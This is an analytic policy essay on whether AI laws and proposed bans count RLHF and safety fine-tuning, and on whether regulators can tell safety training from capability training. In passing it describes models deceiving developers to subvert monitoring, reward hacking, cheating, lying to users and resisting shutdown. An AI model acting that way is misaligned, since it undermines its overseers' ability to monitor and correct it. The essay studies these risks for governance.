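The American figure of 10²⁶ comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required developers of models above that level to report to the government, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's legislature also passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP at a cost above $100 million. It would also have covered a model made by fine-tuning a covered model, if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost more than $10 million. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

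SB 53, which California adopted a year later, has no separate test for fine-tuning. The codified text, published by Counsel Stack, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to a preceding foundation model.

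This wording settles the question that the European recital leaves open. It lists reinforcement learning by name, regardless of the developer's purpose or the effect on capabilities. A developer might still argue that the word "material" excludes a very small safety run, because fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count only when they change the model materially. The more natural reading is that the legislature regarded both as material and added a general phrase to cover other changes. The word "any" further weakens the developer's argument.

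California's definition is less clear than Europe's about the work around the training run because it doesn't mention synthetic data or reward models. If every number in the earlier example is multiplied by ten, the original run takes 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the RLHF 1.5 × 10²⁵, for a total of 9.5 × 10²⁵, just under California's threshold. Counting the private synthetic data as part of the original run raises the total to 1.05 × 10²⁶, which is over the threshold. Even without the synthetic data, the model crosses it if "computing for" reinforcement learning includes the reward model, as its ordinary meaning allows, and the reward model has used more than 0.5 × 10²⁵. Europe counts the synthetic data but not the reward model.

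California's law usually won't cover a firm that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model. It defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, the threshold amount of computing power on it. A company that downloads a model and spends a thousandth of the original computation on RLHF doesn't meet that definition. California has no equivalent of Europe's one-third rule.

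New York and Illinois adopted California's wording. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, originally covered models that had used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million in compute, as well as any model derived from a frontier model by distillation, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended text on the New York State Senate website drops the cost test and the distillation clause, and includes California's sentence on fine-tuning and reinforcement learning almost word for word. The Illinois General Assembly used the same sentence in SB 315, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* confirms that the Act keeps it.

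New York's change narrowed the law where the experimental evidence for new abilities is strongest. When a small model learns from a frontier model's solutions, the law now counts only the small model's own computation, but it counts all the computation used to train a large model to refuse politely. The new definition matches California's, which makes compliance easier for companies that serve both states.

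The question affects few developers so far. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ operations, but that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The firm also notes that a federal executive order creating a voluntary regime for frontier models sets no threshold and leaves that decision to the director of the National Security Agency. Whether the regime will count RLHF therefore depends on the director.

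These laws use computation only to decide who has duties. Several of the harms they address concern how a model tends to behave. SB 53's critical safety incidents include a model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Training on human feedback can reduce such behaviour. It can also make the behaviour harder to see, as Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning showed. The developer must count the FLOP used for the training in both cases.

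### The case for and against counting post-training

Specialists in compute policy disagree about whether thresholds should include post-training. Heim and Koessler, whose 2024 paper defends training compute as a first filter for finding models that deserve scrutiny, opposed including it. Their position fits early models such as InstructGPT, for which reinforcement learning was such a small share of training compute that including it would have complicated the count and barely changed the total. A filter also works best when a regulator can apply it early, and the size of the pre-training run is known before the amount of post-training.

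Pistillo and Villalobos, in a 2025 paper on legal loopholes in compute thresholds, worried that developers could use fine-tuning and similar techniques to raise capabilities while staying under the limit. They favoured counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training. Regulators could then ignore trivial cases, but the rule adds a second threshold, near which a small change can decide whether all of the fine-tuning counts. In the European example, the RLHF comes to 19% of pre-training, so all of it would count, but without the safety part it comes to 11% and none of it would. Exempting 0.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP of safety training would therefore remove the whole 1.5 × 10²⁴, and the total would fall from 10.5 to 9.0 × 10²⁴.

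Casper and colleagues (2025) proposed seven principles for accounting standards on AI cost and compute. They wanted standards that are hard to game, that different companies and jurisdictions can apply consistently, and that do not discourage developers from reducing risk. For human-feedback training, the last aim conflicts with the other two. If developers can exclude safety training from their totals, they have a reason to label more of their training as safety, and two companies may draw the boundary differently.

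The case for leaving post-training out of compute counts has weakened as post-training has grown. In July 2025, xAI announced that it had run reinforcement learning for its model Grok 4 at the scale of pre-training. A developer that used 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for each would total 1.2 × 10²⁵, above the European threshold of 10²⁵, but would fall well under it if only pre-training counted. Leading companies seldom publish the split, so outsiders can't say what share is typical at the end of 2026. Most of the growth comes from training with verifiable rewards. RLHF may still be a small part of total training compute, and safety fine-tuning a smaller one.

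Counting post-training compute catches developers who do a great deal of post-training, but it misses effective techniques that use little compute. Low-compute enhancements of the kind Davidson and colleagues reviewed typically add less than 1% to total training compute, so the total barely changes whether or not the law counts them. To catch these techniques, a regulator would have to test what the model can do.

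### Rules on what a model is trained to do

Some rules concern the behaviour that training produces, whatever the amount of computation. The EU's 2026 amendments ban AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent. Under the new Article 5(1a), a provider breaks the ban if the system is meant to produce such material, or if its design, training or capabilities make such output reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and it lacks adequate safeguards. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) lists "refusal training", filters and data cleaning as examples of safeguards. It also makes clear that the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical capability to generate images.

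The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) notes that capability alone does not trigger it, and that for general-purpose image, video and audio tools the practical question is whether the safeguards are adequate. The legislators thus regulated a tool's propensity to produce prohibited output, not its capability to do so. A provider that relies on refusal training must show that the training reduces this output, taking into account foreseeable attempts to get around it. This standard is demanding because further fine-tuning can readily weaken refusals. The text does not require a safeguard to withstand "significant technical modification", but it is unclear whether a user's cheap fine-tuning run counts as significant.

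China regulates the human feedback itself. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require developers who use human annotation to write clear rules for annotators, train them, and check samples of their work. If a service produces illegal content, the provider must correct it by measures such as further training the model. A more detailed technical standard from 2024, which became a national standard in 2025, tells developers to write separate rules for functional annotation, which makes a model useful, and safety annotation. A reviewer must approve every safety annotation. The standard also sets targets for the model, which should refuse at least 95% of the test questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer.

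China already asks developers to keep safety feedback separate from other feedback, and a rule exempting safety fine-tuning would need the same separation. China's requirement applies to data labelling, where separation is easier than in a training run that mixes both kinds of feedback. The scope of an exemption would also depend on how it defined safety. China's list of risks that annotators must cover includes discrimination and commercial violations, but it begins with content that violates "core socialist values". An exemption modelled on that list would cover training a model to avoid political criticism.

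American laws on companion chatbots, which simulate friends or partners, mostly regulate the finished product. California's SB 243 and New York's companion law require operators to tell users that they are talking to a machine and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Neither law forbids a training method, and an operator can comply by using a filter or a fixed message.

Tennessee's SB 1493, as introduced in December 2025, would make it a felony to knowingly train an AI system to encourage suicide, provide emotional support through open-ended conversation, or develop an emotional relationship with a user. This comes closer to regulating RLHF directly than any compute threshold does, because developers use human feedback to shape how a chatbot talks to people. The bill is broad enough to cause trouble for safety training too. A developer that rewards a model for responding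 kindly to a distressed user, and for continuing the conversation until the user agrees to call a helpline, might be training it to provide emotional support.

The word "knowingly" would also exclude accidents such as the GPT-4o update, which OpenAI did not intend to make sycophantic. Yet under a law that punishes the intention to train a harmful behaviour, a developer that deliberately trained a gentle, attentive assistant would have to consult a lawyer.

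## Would proposed bans and pauses cover human-feedback training?

The laws in force allow training above a compute threshold but attach duties to the resulting model. Several proposals would stop the training instead. Most of them would cover RLHF in some cases, and none plainly exempts safety fine-tuning. They differ in whether they limit the scale of training, a training method, research on methods, or the capability of the finished model. The same RLHF run can therefore be legal under one proposal and a crime under another.

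### The MIRI draft agreement

The most explicit text is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt to work towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. A Coalition Technical Body would run the agreement, and either government could veto its decisions.

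Article II defines a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters, and lists fine-tuning and reinforcement learning among the examples. The definition also covers direct preference optimisation, which changes parameters too, and it applies whatever the developer's purpose. Training a reward model is a separate run under this definition, whereas the European Commission leaves reward models out of its count. The definition excludes prompting, which changes no parameters.

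Article IV bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP. Runs between 10²² FLOP and those limits need approval, and smaller runs do not. Post-training includes any training of a model that existed before the agreement took effect, so a developer couldn't avoid the 10²³ limit by calling such a run "continued pre-training".

The times and costs below are for three RLHF runs on an existing open model, such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The times assume 16 NVIDIA H100 chips, the largest cluster that the draft lets anyone keep outside monitored facilities. The costs are scaled down from MIRI's estimate of about $1 million for 10²⁴ FLOP.

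| RLHF run | Time on 16 H100s | Rough cost | Status under Article IV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ FLOP | 18 hours | $1,000 | Free, with no report |
| 5 × 10²² FLOP | 5 weeks | $50,000 | Needs approval |
| 5 × 10²³ FLOP | 1 year | $500,000 | Banned |

The reinforcement learning for InstructGPT took about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, so OpenAI could have done it without telling anyone.

Before the run of 5 × 10²² FLOP starts, the developer must hand over all its training code and data and an estimate of the total computation. For the nerve-agent run, that data would include the prompts about nerve agents and the labellers' verdicts on the answers. An American and a Chinese inspector, both physically present, must each approve the run in writing. They also check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. MIRI expects the list to allow algorithms that existed before the agreement, so standard RLHF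 should pass, while a new variant would count as evidence of forbidden research. The Technical Body can ask for copies of the model during training and can pause the run if it sees worrying capabilities or behaviour, which is the only point in Article IV where a model's propensities matter.

The treaty would prohibit the run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP whatever the labellers prefer. Article II also presumes that unauthorised development beyond the limits aims at superintelligence, so it would presume this even of a developer who used that much compute to train refusals. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1 would also have exceeded the limit. It used about 5% as much compute as pre-training, which Scher and colleagues estimate at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so roughly 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

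Two details would need settling before anyone signed. Articles II and IV apply the limits to each run, with no rule for adding up successive runs on one model. A developer could therefore do five RLHF runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP, each under the ban, unless inspectors refused them. The treatment of new models is also unclear. Scher and colleagues say in their notes that the 10²³ limit is meant for models made before the agreement, but Article II defines post-training as any run after pre-training. If a developer pre-trained a new model with 5 × 10²³ FLOP and then did 2 × 10²³ of RLHF, the total would be below 10²⁴, but the RLHF would be illegal on the literal wording.

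### Exemptions in the draft

Article IV allows the Technical Body to exempt specific activities. It lists safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology as examples, but not safety fine-tuning. An ordinary safety evaluation doesn't update parameters, so it isn't a training run and needs no exemption. The drafters may have had in mind tests in which evaluators fine-tune a model to bring out hidden abilities. MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, describes the exemption more broadly, as covering specialised runs "for narrow safety or medical purposes". A refusal-training run could fit that description.

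The head of the Technical Body can also exempt activities that he or she considers safe, unless Washington or Beijing objects. The two governments would therefore have to agree on what safety means, which may be difficult because China's standard for annotators starts with "core socialist values".

The clause also doesn't mention the 10²³ FLOP limit on post-training, which is the limit that matters most for RLHF. It permits exempted runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and presumes approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. A safety run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP on an old model probably qualifies for presumed approval, but a careful negotiator would want the clause to state this explicitly.

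### Why the limits are so low

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but they limit training computation instead. Nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and tests can reveal a dangerous ability only after the model exists. Nobody knows how much computation superintelligence would take, either. They chose 10²⁴ FLOP because they expect models trained at that scale with current algorithms to be safe, and because it leaves some margin in case algorithms improve.

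The draft sets a lower limit on post-training for a separate reason. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and had published the parameters of many of them. A treaty can't stop people from using those copies, but it can stop large modifications to them. The draft covers RLHF mainly because it is a way to modify models that have already been released.

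Better algorithms would wear the limits down. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If C₀ is the amount needed today, the amount needed after t years is

C(t) = C₀ / 3ᵗ.

A model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train now would take 3.3 × 10²³ in a year and 1.1 × 10²³ in two. MIRI thinks the compute needed has recently been falling even faster than this, and expects a year or two to pass before any agreement takes effect.

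Post-training that uses little compute is harder for this scheme to handle. The fine-tuning that Davidson and colleagues reviewed typically used less than 1% of the compute of the original training, and 1% for R1 is 4 × 10²² FLOP. A run of that size needs approval but isn't banned by the compute limit, so controlling it would depend on the inspectors and their list of techniques.

Commenters on MIRI's explanation of the limits raised two practical objections. One thought superintelligence might need only about 10²⁰ FLOP, or 27 hours on a single H100, and wanted a plan that doesn't depend on policing training at that scale, since nobody could. Another noted that 10²⁴ FLOP is a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of California's, and predicted resistance from people who think those laws already go far enough. This commenter still supported the proposal, and suspected that the existing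 thresholds were based more on politics than on safety analysis.

The lack of an explicit exemption for safety fine-tuning fits the drafters' view that it works poorly. They point out that current models cheat on tasks and lie to users despite their developers' best efforts, and that people can easily get around the models' safeguards. Readers who accept this will see little reason to exempt a large training run just because its purpose is safety, but those who think RLHF already prevents a good deal of harm will see the lack of an exemption as a real drawback.

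The treaty would still allow small safety experiments. By the formula 6 · P · D, and ignoring the compute used for sampling, a 7-billion-parameter model like those that Wen and colleagues studied could train on about 240 billion tokens before reaching 10²² FLOP. That leaves plenty of room for academic work but less for research that needs a large model, and much of the follow-up research that Christiano had hoped for turned out to need one. The treaty would lift the restrictions only after alignment researchers had built a record of solving such problems over many years, so the size of the experiments they may run would directly affect how long the halt lasts.

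### Research on better training methods

Article VIII restricts improvements to methods for training general-purpose AI that would significantly increase capabilities towards superintelligence or "dramatically reduce" the computation needed. It applies to experiments of any size. A division of the Technical Body would sort this work into controlled research, which governments monitor, and banned research, which nobody may fund, teach, publish or host. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted as long as it does not advance general abilities.

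Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea". They think it necessary because AI improves through both computation and algorithms, so limiting only one would still allow progress through the other. They also worry about sudden jumps like the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which by one estimate cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. They mention future methods that make much better use of fine-tuning as a major risk to the agreement, and a greatly improved form of RLHF would be such a method.

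Running RLHF as developers know it today is not research on a new method, so Article VIII would not restrict a refusal-training run. It is less clear what the article would mean for people who study training, because its notes are broader than its text. Direct preference optimisation saved computation only on preference training, a small part of the total, so it hardly cut the cost of building a powerful model "dramatically", the article's term. According to the notes, however, a ban would need to cover all research that might make AI more efficient to train or more capable, explicitly including post-training algorithms. On that reading, the direct preference optimisation paper would have been illegal to publish. Cai and colleagues' curriculum, which expanded what models could solve, looks restricted on either reading.

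The draft could also cover research meant to improve safety training. A method that reduces the safety tax makes the released model more capable than it would be without the method, though perhaps no more capable than it was before safety training. The division would have to choose which comparison counts. It could later revise that choice, since the draft lets it redraw the categories as conditions change, and lets its director redraw them immediately for thirty days in an emergency.

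Governments would check compliance by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical. They concede that a government could abuse these powers, but think the present course is more dangerous because it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence.

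### A ban on agents that plan far ahead

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Science, 2024), Cohen, Kolt, Bengio, Hadfield and Russell focus instead on systems that plan over long periods far better than people do. If such a system is designed to maximise its reward, and people may at some point withhold that reward, it has a strong incentive to remove their control over it. Tests are unlikely to reveal this tendency in a sufficiently capable agent, so they would forbid developers to build sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents" and strictly control the resources needed to build them.

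A long-term planning agent is an algorithm designed to make plans and to prefer those it expects to serve its goal better over a long time. Whether a system meets this definition depends on how far ahead its goal requires it to plan, not on whether the reward comes from a person or a program.

In ordinary RLHF for a chatbot, the model is rewarded at the end of each answer, and what it writes in one conversation doesn't affect its reward in the next. A ban on long-term planners would therefore not cover the nerve-agent run at any scale. The controls on resources could still affect the run. If a large pre-trained model counts as a resource for building long-term planners, its owner may need permission to hold it even before training it with human feedback.

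The boundary is harder to draw when people or reward models judge an agent that has worked for hours or days. The horizon then covers the whole task, and human feedback on the result rewards planning as much as a unit test does. A ban could also restrict safety training, because one remedy that worked in Anthropic's reward-hacking experiments was RLHF on more varied situations, which could include long tasks. A strict ban would prevent both the most capable agents and the use of that remedy on them. A looser ban, with a horizon such as a month, would allow both.

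A developer could also train a model only on short answers and then put it inside a program that plans. Cohen and colleagues' definition can still apply to the combination, because it describes what an algorithm is designed to do, not how it was trained. A regulator who looked only at training records would miss the combination.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In the United States, the broadest bill is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would impose a permanent ban based on a system's capabilities and a temporary pause based on scale. The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Its supporters include current AI company staff, among them a researcher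 in OpenAI's Safety Systems group.

The pause would start at once. It would cover work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has clear rules (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before release (Roll Call, 2026, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*).

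Whether the pause applies depends on the size of the model, not the size of the RLHF run. If "work" on an advanced system includes adjusting an existing one, which is the natural reading, then a refusal-training run of 10²¹ FLOP on a model above the line would have to stop. If users discovered during the pause that a certain phrasing gets nerve-agent instructions out of such a model, the developer could filter the output or withdraw the model, as OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o, but could not train the fault away. Developers of smaller models could do as much RLHF as they liked, so long as total training compute stayed below the line.

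The permanent ban defines its target by capability. Sanders and Casar's first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, described a system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities matching or exceeding people's across a broad range of tasks. Their release on the introduced bill, reprinted by the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, instead describes AI that exceeds human performance across most domains or that could destroy or disempower humanity. It omits the phrase about modification.

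That phrase would matter a great deal for RLHF. If light fine-tuning could turn a rambling base model into a system that matches human experts, the earlier wording would already class the base model as superintelligence. RLHF that merely elicits an ability would then not change the model's legal status, and neither would safety fine-tuning, because a few cheap training runs can strip a model's refusals. Without the phrase, a developer can argue that the base model is legal and only the elicitation breaks the law. The phrase raises a difficulty similar to the one in Li and Liu's test, because somebody has to decide how much further training still counts as "easily".

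### Traits that could lead to superintelligence

The bill also bans systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes as any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, and nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of them. The reports name five:

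- the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research;
- getting around restrictions to hack into computers;
- helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
- deceiving humans;
- modifying its own functions.

RLHF affects several of these traits, and deception is the most awkward case. Wen and colleagues' experiments showed that an ordinary RLHF run can make a model deceptive without anyone intending it. A safety-only run against lying mainly makes a model deceive less often. If the ban covers the capacity to deceive, as the wording on AI research suggests, a truthful model that could deceive if asked is still illegal. If it covers only systems that actually deceive, good safety training might keep a model legal. Europe's ban on sexual deepfakes avoids this ambiguity by making legality depend on the provider's safeguards.

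The sponsors do give safety training a role, though they don't name it. The new department would "supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities" such as subverting shutdown commands or conducting unauthorised cyberattacks. Removing an ability from an existing model normally takes further training, so the department would have to permit some runs on systems that the bill forbids anyone to possess. Neither summary explains how this duty fits with the pause. The examples also mix capability with propensity. RLHF can teach a model not to resist shutdown, but a model that can break into a network keeps that ability after it learns to refuse.

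Reason objects that the bill punishes systems for what they might do and would outlaw models that companies already run. When the sponsors introduced it, they said that today's models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI, both of which are traits the bill lists. Its penalties, up to 20 years in prison, apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. This is a serious risk for developers using RLHF, because a company that knows human feedback can bring out dormant abilities, and trains anyway without testing for them, might count as reckless even if it only wanted a more polite model.

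In response to a similar worry, Casar said the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. The Alliance for Secure AI, a group that shares the sponsors' concern about superintelligence, praised them for acting but asked for "a more measured approach".

### Bans on AI that builds AI

Casar has since called for a narrower law. In November 2026 he told an interviewer that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI, would be a priority in the new Congress and might win Republican votes. When asked how it would work, he pointed to the larger bill, which according to Reason uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it. Shortly before his remark, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about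 twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI's use in research.

If a narrow law copied the precursor trait, it would ban systems *able* to automate AI research, and an RLHF run would be illegal whenever the resulting model had that ability. If the law instead banned the activity itself, the run's legality would depend on who did the work. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* describes that activity as models building more advanced versions of themselves without human input. A run in which people write the demonstrations, rank the answers and choose the settings falls well outside that description.

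Constitutional AI comes closer to being covered, because its only human input is about ten principles and the labels for helpfulness. An activity ban with a strict test of human input would push developers who train refusals this way back to human labellers. At Lambert's prices, 100,000 comparisons would cost $100,000 or more instead of less than $1,000. A sensible draft would distinguish an AI that grades answers from one that decides what to build.

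Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposes a general pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. He would also require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. RLHF would remain an ordinary part of development under this plan. The government could block a run it judged risky, but it would presumably decide based on the model and the evidence, so it would be unlikely to block a refusal-training run. The wait could affect RLHF more, because a developer that wanted its newest model to grade answers for its successor's safety training might have to use an older and worse grader for two or three months. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning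 rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), signed by more than 1,100 AI company employees, urges the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. This request would not limit any training run, though such tools could later be used to enforce a limit.

### The same run under each proposal

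| Proposal | What it targets | Ordinary RLHF run | Safety-only run |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, Article IV | Scale of the run | Free up to 10²² FLOP; approval up to 10²³; banned above that on existing models | The same, unless the Technical Body exempts it |
| MIRI draft, Article VIII | Research | Known methods unaffected; much better ones restricted | The same |
| Cohen and colleagues | Method and capability | Outside the ban if the reward covers one answer | Outside, unless it trains a highly capable agent over long tasks |
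| Sanders–Casar pause | Scale of the model | Stops at 10²⁵ operations or more | Probably stops too |
| Sanders–Casar ban | Resulting capability | Illegal if the model has a listed trait | Illegal unless it removes the trait |
| Casar's narrower bill | AI's role in development, or resulting capability | Depends on the draft | Human feedback is safer legally than AI feedback |
| Amodei's plan | Assessed risk, and AI's role in development | Legal unless the government blocks it | Legal, perhaps with an older AI grader |

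The two scale rules can treat the same kind of work in opposite ways. The MIRI draft would ban an RLHF run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP on DeepSeek-R1, but the Sanders–Casar pause would allow it because the model's total stays at about 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A run of 10²¹ FLOP on a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would need no approval under the MIRI draft but would have to stop under the pause. The results differ because the MIRI rule is based on how much a run could change a model, while the pause is based on how powerful the model already is. For a small run that only teaches refusals, the MIRI rule is much more permissive.

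## Can a regulator tell safety fine-tuning from capability training?

An exemption for safety fine-tuning works only if an inspector can recognise such training, but developers often train for several things at once. An RLHF run might use 100,000 prompts, with labellers choosing the more helpful answer for 70,000, the less harmful one for 20,000, and the more honest one for 10,000. A regulator could classify this run by its stated purpose, algorithm, data and reward, compute, or measured effect on the model.

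### Stated purpose

To establish the purpose of a run, an inspector would read the proposal for it, the instructions to labellers and the staff's messages about it. European law already considers purpose when a high-risk AI system is changed. A change can count as a "substantial modification" if it alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. But *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, points out that general-purpose models have no intended purpose in this sense. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, also describes the purpose of such models as harder to discern.

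The example run has three purposes, so the inspector needs a rule for runs with mixed purposes. If the rule goes by the main purpose, the run counts as capability training and its 30,000 safety prompts are not exempt. If any safety purpose is enough to exempt a run, the 70,000 helpfulness prompts are exempt too.

A developer could describe all 100,000 prompts as alignment without lying, because "alignment" can mean giving users what they want as well as teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, a researcher's list of projects that serve both aims, names RLHF as the most prominent example of alignment work that also improves capabilities. People can also apply the label out of habit. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) observe in *Safetywashing* that people tend to count work as safety research when a safety team or a famous safety researcher produces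 it.

This test can also disadvantage honest developers. A product team that trains a model to stop inventing facts, because customers complained, has a commercial purpose, so it would not get the exemption that a safety team would get for the same training run.

### Algorithm

Here the inspector compares the training code with a list of methods, as under the MIRI draft. In the example run, this comparison can't distinguish safety fine-tuning from capability training, because all three groups of prompts pass through the same code.

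Sorting techniques by method also doesn't reliably show how they affect a model's abilities. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) classifies techniques partly by how much of the model they change. It groups RLHF with distillation because both involve training a separate model. Yet distillation added abilities in Yue and colleagues' tests, while light RLHF mostly brings out existing ones. Machine unlearning, which removes knowledge from a model, appears in two groups, depending on how the developer does it.

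If a rule lists RLHF by name, a developer can avoid it by switching to direct preference optimisation. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, a paper on firms that modify other companies' models, warn that if a rule targets only some kinds of modification, people may develop others that raise the risk. The list would also burden honest developers who use a listed method for a small training run to teach a model to refuse requests.

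### Training data and reward

The data tell an inspector much more, and checking a declared mixture is cheap. If the inspector reads 400 random prompts from the example run, the margin of error on the 30% safety share is

1.96 · √(0.3 · 0.7 / 400) = 0.045,

or about 4.5 percentage points. A developer whose run contained only 10% safety prompts would have little chance of passing it off as 30%.

An inspector can't identify safety fine-tuning from the prompts alone. Bai and colleagues' crowd workers marked the more harmful of two answers, so a developer who rewarded the marked answers would train the model to do harm with the same prompts and labels. The inspector therefore has to see how the developer turns labels into rewards, and should run the reward model on sample pairs to check which answer it scores higher.

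The honesty prompts are the easiest to use for capability training under a safety label. A developer could make all 10,000 of them difficult science questions and reward correct answers. This is honesty training in a loose sense, but it is also ordinary training in answering science questions. A stricter definition would require rewarding the model for admitting ignorance when it would otherwise guess wrong. To apply it, the inspector has to find out what the model knew before the training run.

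A test based on subject matter would also cover runs it shouldn't. One criterion Williams and colleagues consider is whether a developer has fine-tuned a model on data about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A run that teaches a model to refuse questions about nerve agents meets that criterion. They add that it may be impossible to separate such data from general biology data.

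Even if a developer discloses its fine-tuning data completely and honestly, a regulator may not be able to tell from the data how the model will change. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) studied fine-tuning data that changed models' behaviour in ways that nobody could see by reading it. Searching the data for keywords and related meanings also detected none of the changes. The researchers' method predicts such changes before training, using between a tenth and about a quarter of the computer time that fine-tuning takes. It predicted the direction of the changes correctly, but not their size. On one test, it predicted that a model would show the behaviour 23.2% of the time, but the rate after fine-tuning was 63.4%.

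### Amount of compute

An inspector can work out a run's total compute from chip and token logs, but a regulator who wanted to deduct the safety part would need a way to divide that total. Suppose that a helpfulness exchange in the example run averages 1,000 tokens, a refusal 200 and an honesty exchange 400. The three groups then use 70 million, 4 million and 4 million tokens, so safety prompts make up 30% of the prompts but only about 10% of the tokens. If the run took 10²² FLOP, a developer could deduct 3 × 10²¹ by counting prompts or about 1 × 10²¹ by counting tokens. Unless the rule specifies the unit, the developer could triple the exemption by counting prompts, without falsifying anything.

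A regulator could instead exempt every run below some size. Williams and colleagues object that developers can stop just short of such a limit, and that small runs can remove a model's safeguards. The exemption would cover training that removes refusals as well as training that adds them. It would also leave out some genuine safety work. Anthropic found that more varied training situations reduced misbehaviour in agentic tasks, and those tasks are long, so training on them takes far more compute than training on short refusals.

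### Which safety tests measure capability?

The remaining approach is to test how the training run changed the model. A regulator would need safety tests that measure more than general capability. Ren and colleagues, mostly at the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, studied which tests do this. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability gains as safety progress.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models and 27 base models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, common sense and mathematics. The scores form a matrix B, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and the researchers rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then found the first principal component, PC₁, the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differ most. A model's capability score is its position along that line:

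capability score of model i = (B · PC₁)ᵢ.

The capability score accounted for 70.8% of the variation among the chat models and 78.3% among the base models. The researchers calculated the Spearman correlation between this score and each safety benchmark, with the benchmarks scored so that higher means safer. The correlation is 100% when two tests rank the models identically, 0 when the rankings are unrelated, and −100% when they are opposite. They called a correlation below 40% low. The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average.

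| What the test measures | Benchmark | Correlation with capability, chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that people prefer | MT-Bench; Chatbot Arena | 78.7%; 62.1% |
| Knowledge of moral norms | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding popular errors | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Hard questions for research on supervising AI | GPQA; QuALITY | 77.7%; 88.8% |
| Coping with tricky or altered text | ANLI; AdvGLUE; AdvGLUE++ | 81.5%; 65.5%; 45.8% |
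| Absence of bias | Discrim-Eval; CrowS-Pairs; BBQ (ambiguous questions) | 33.2%; 28.5%; −37.3% |
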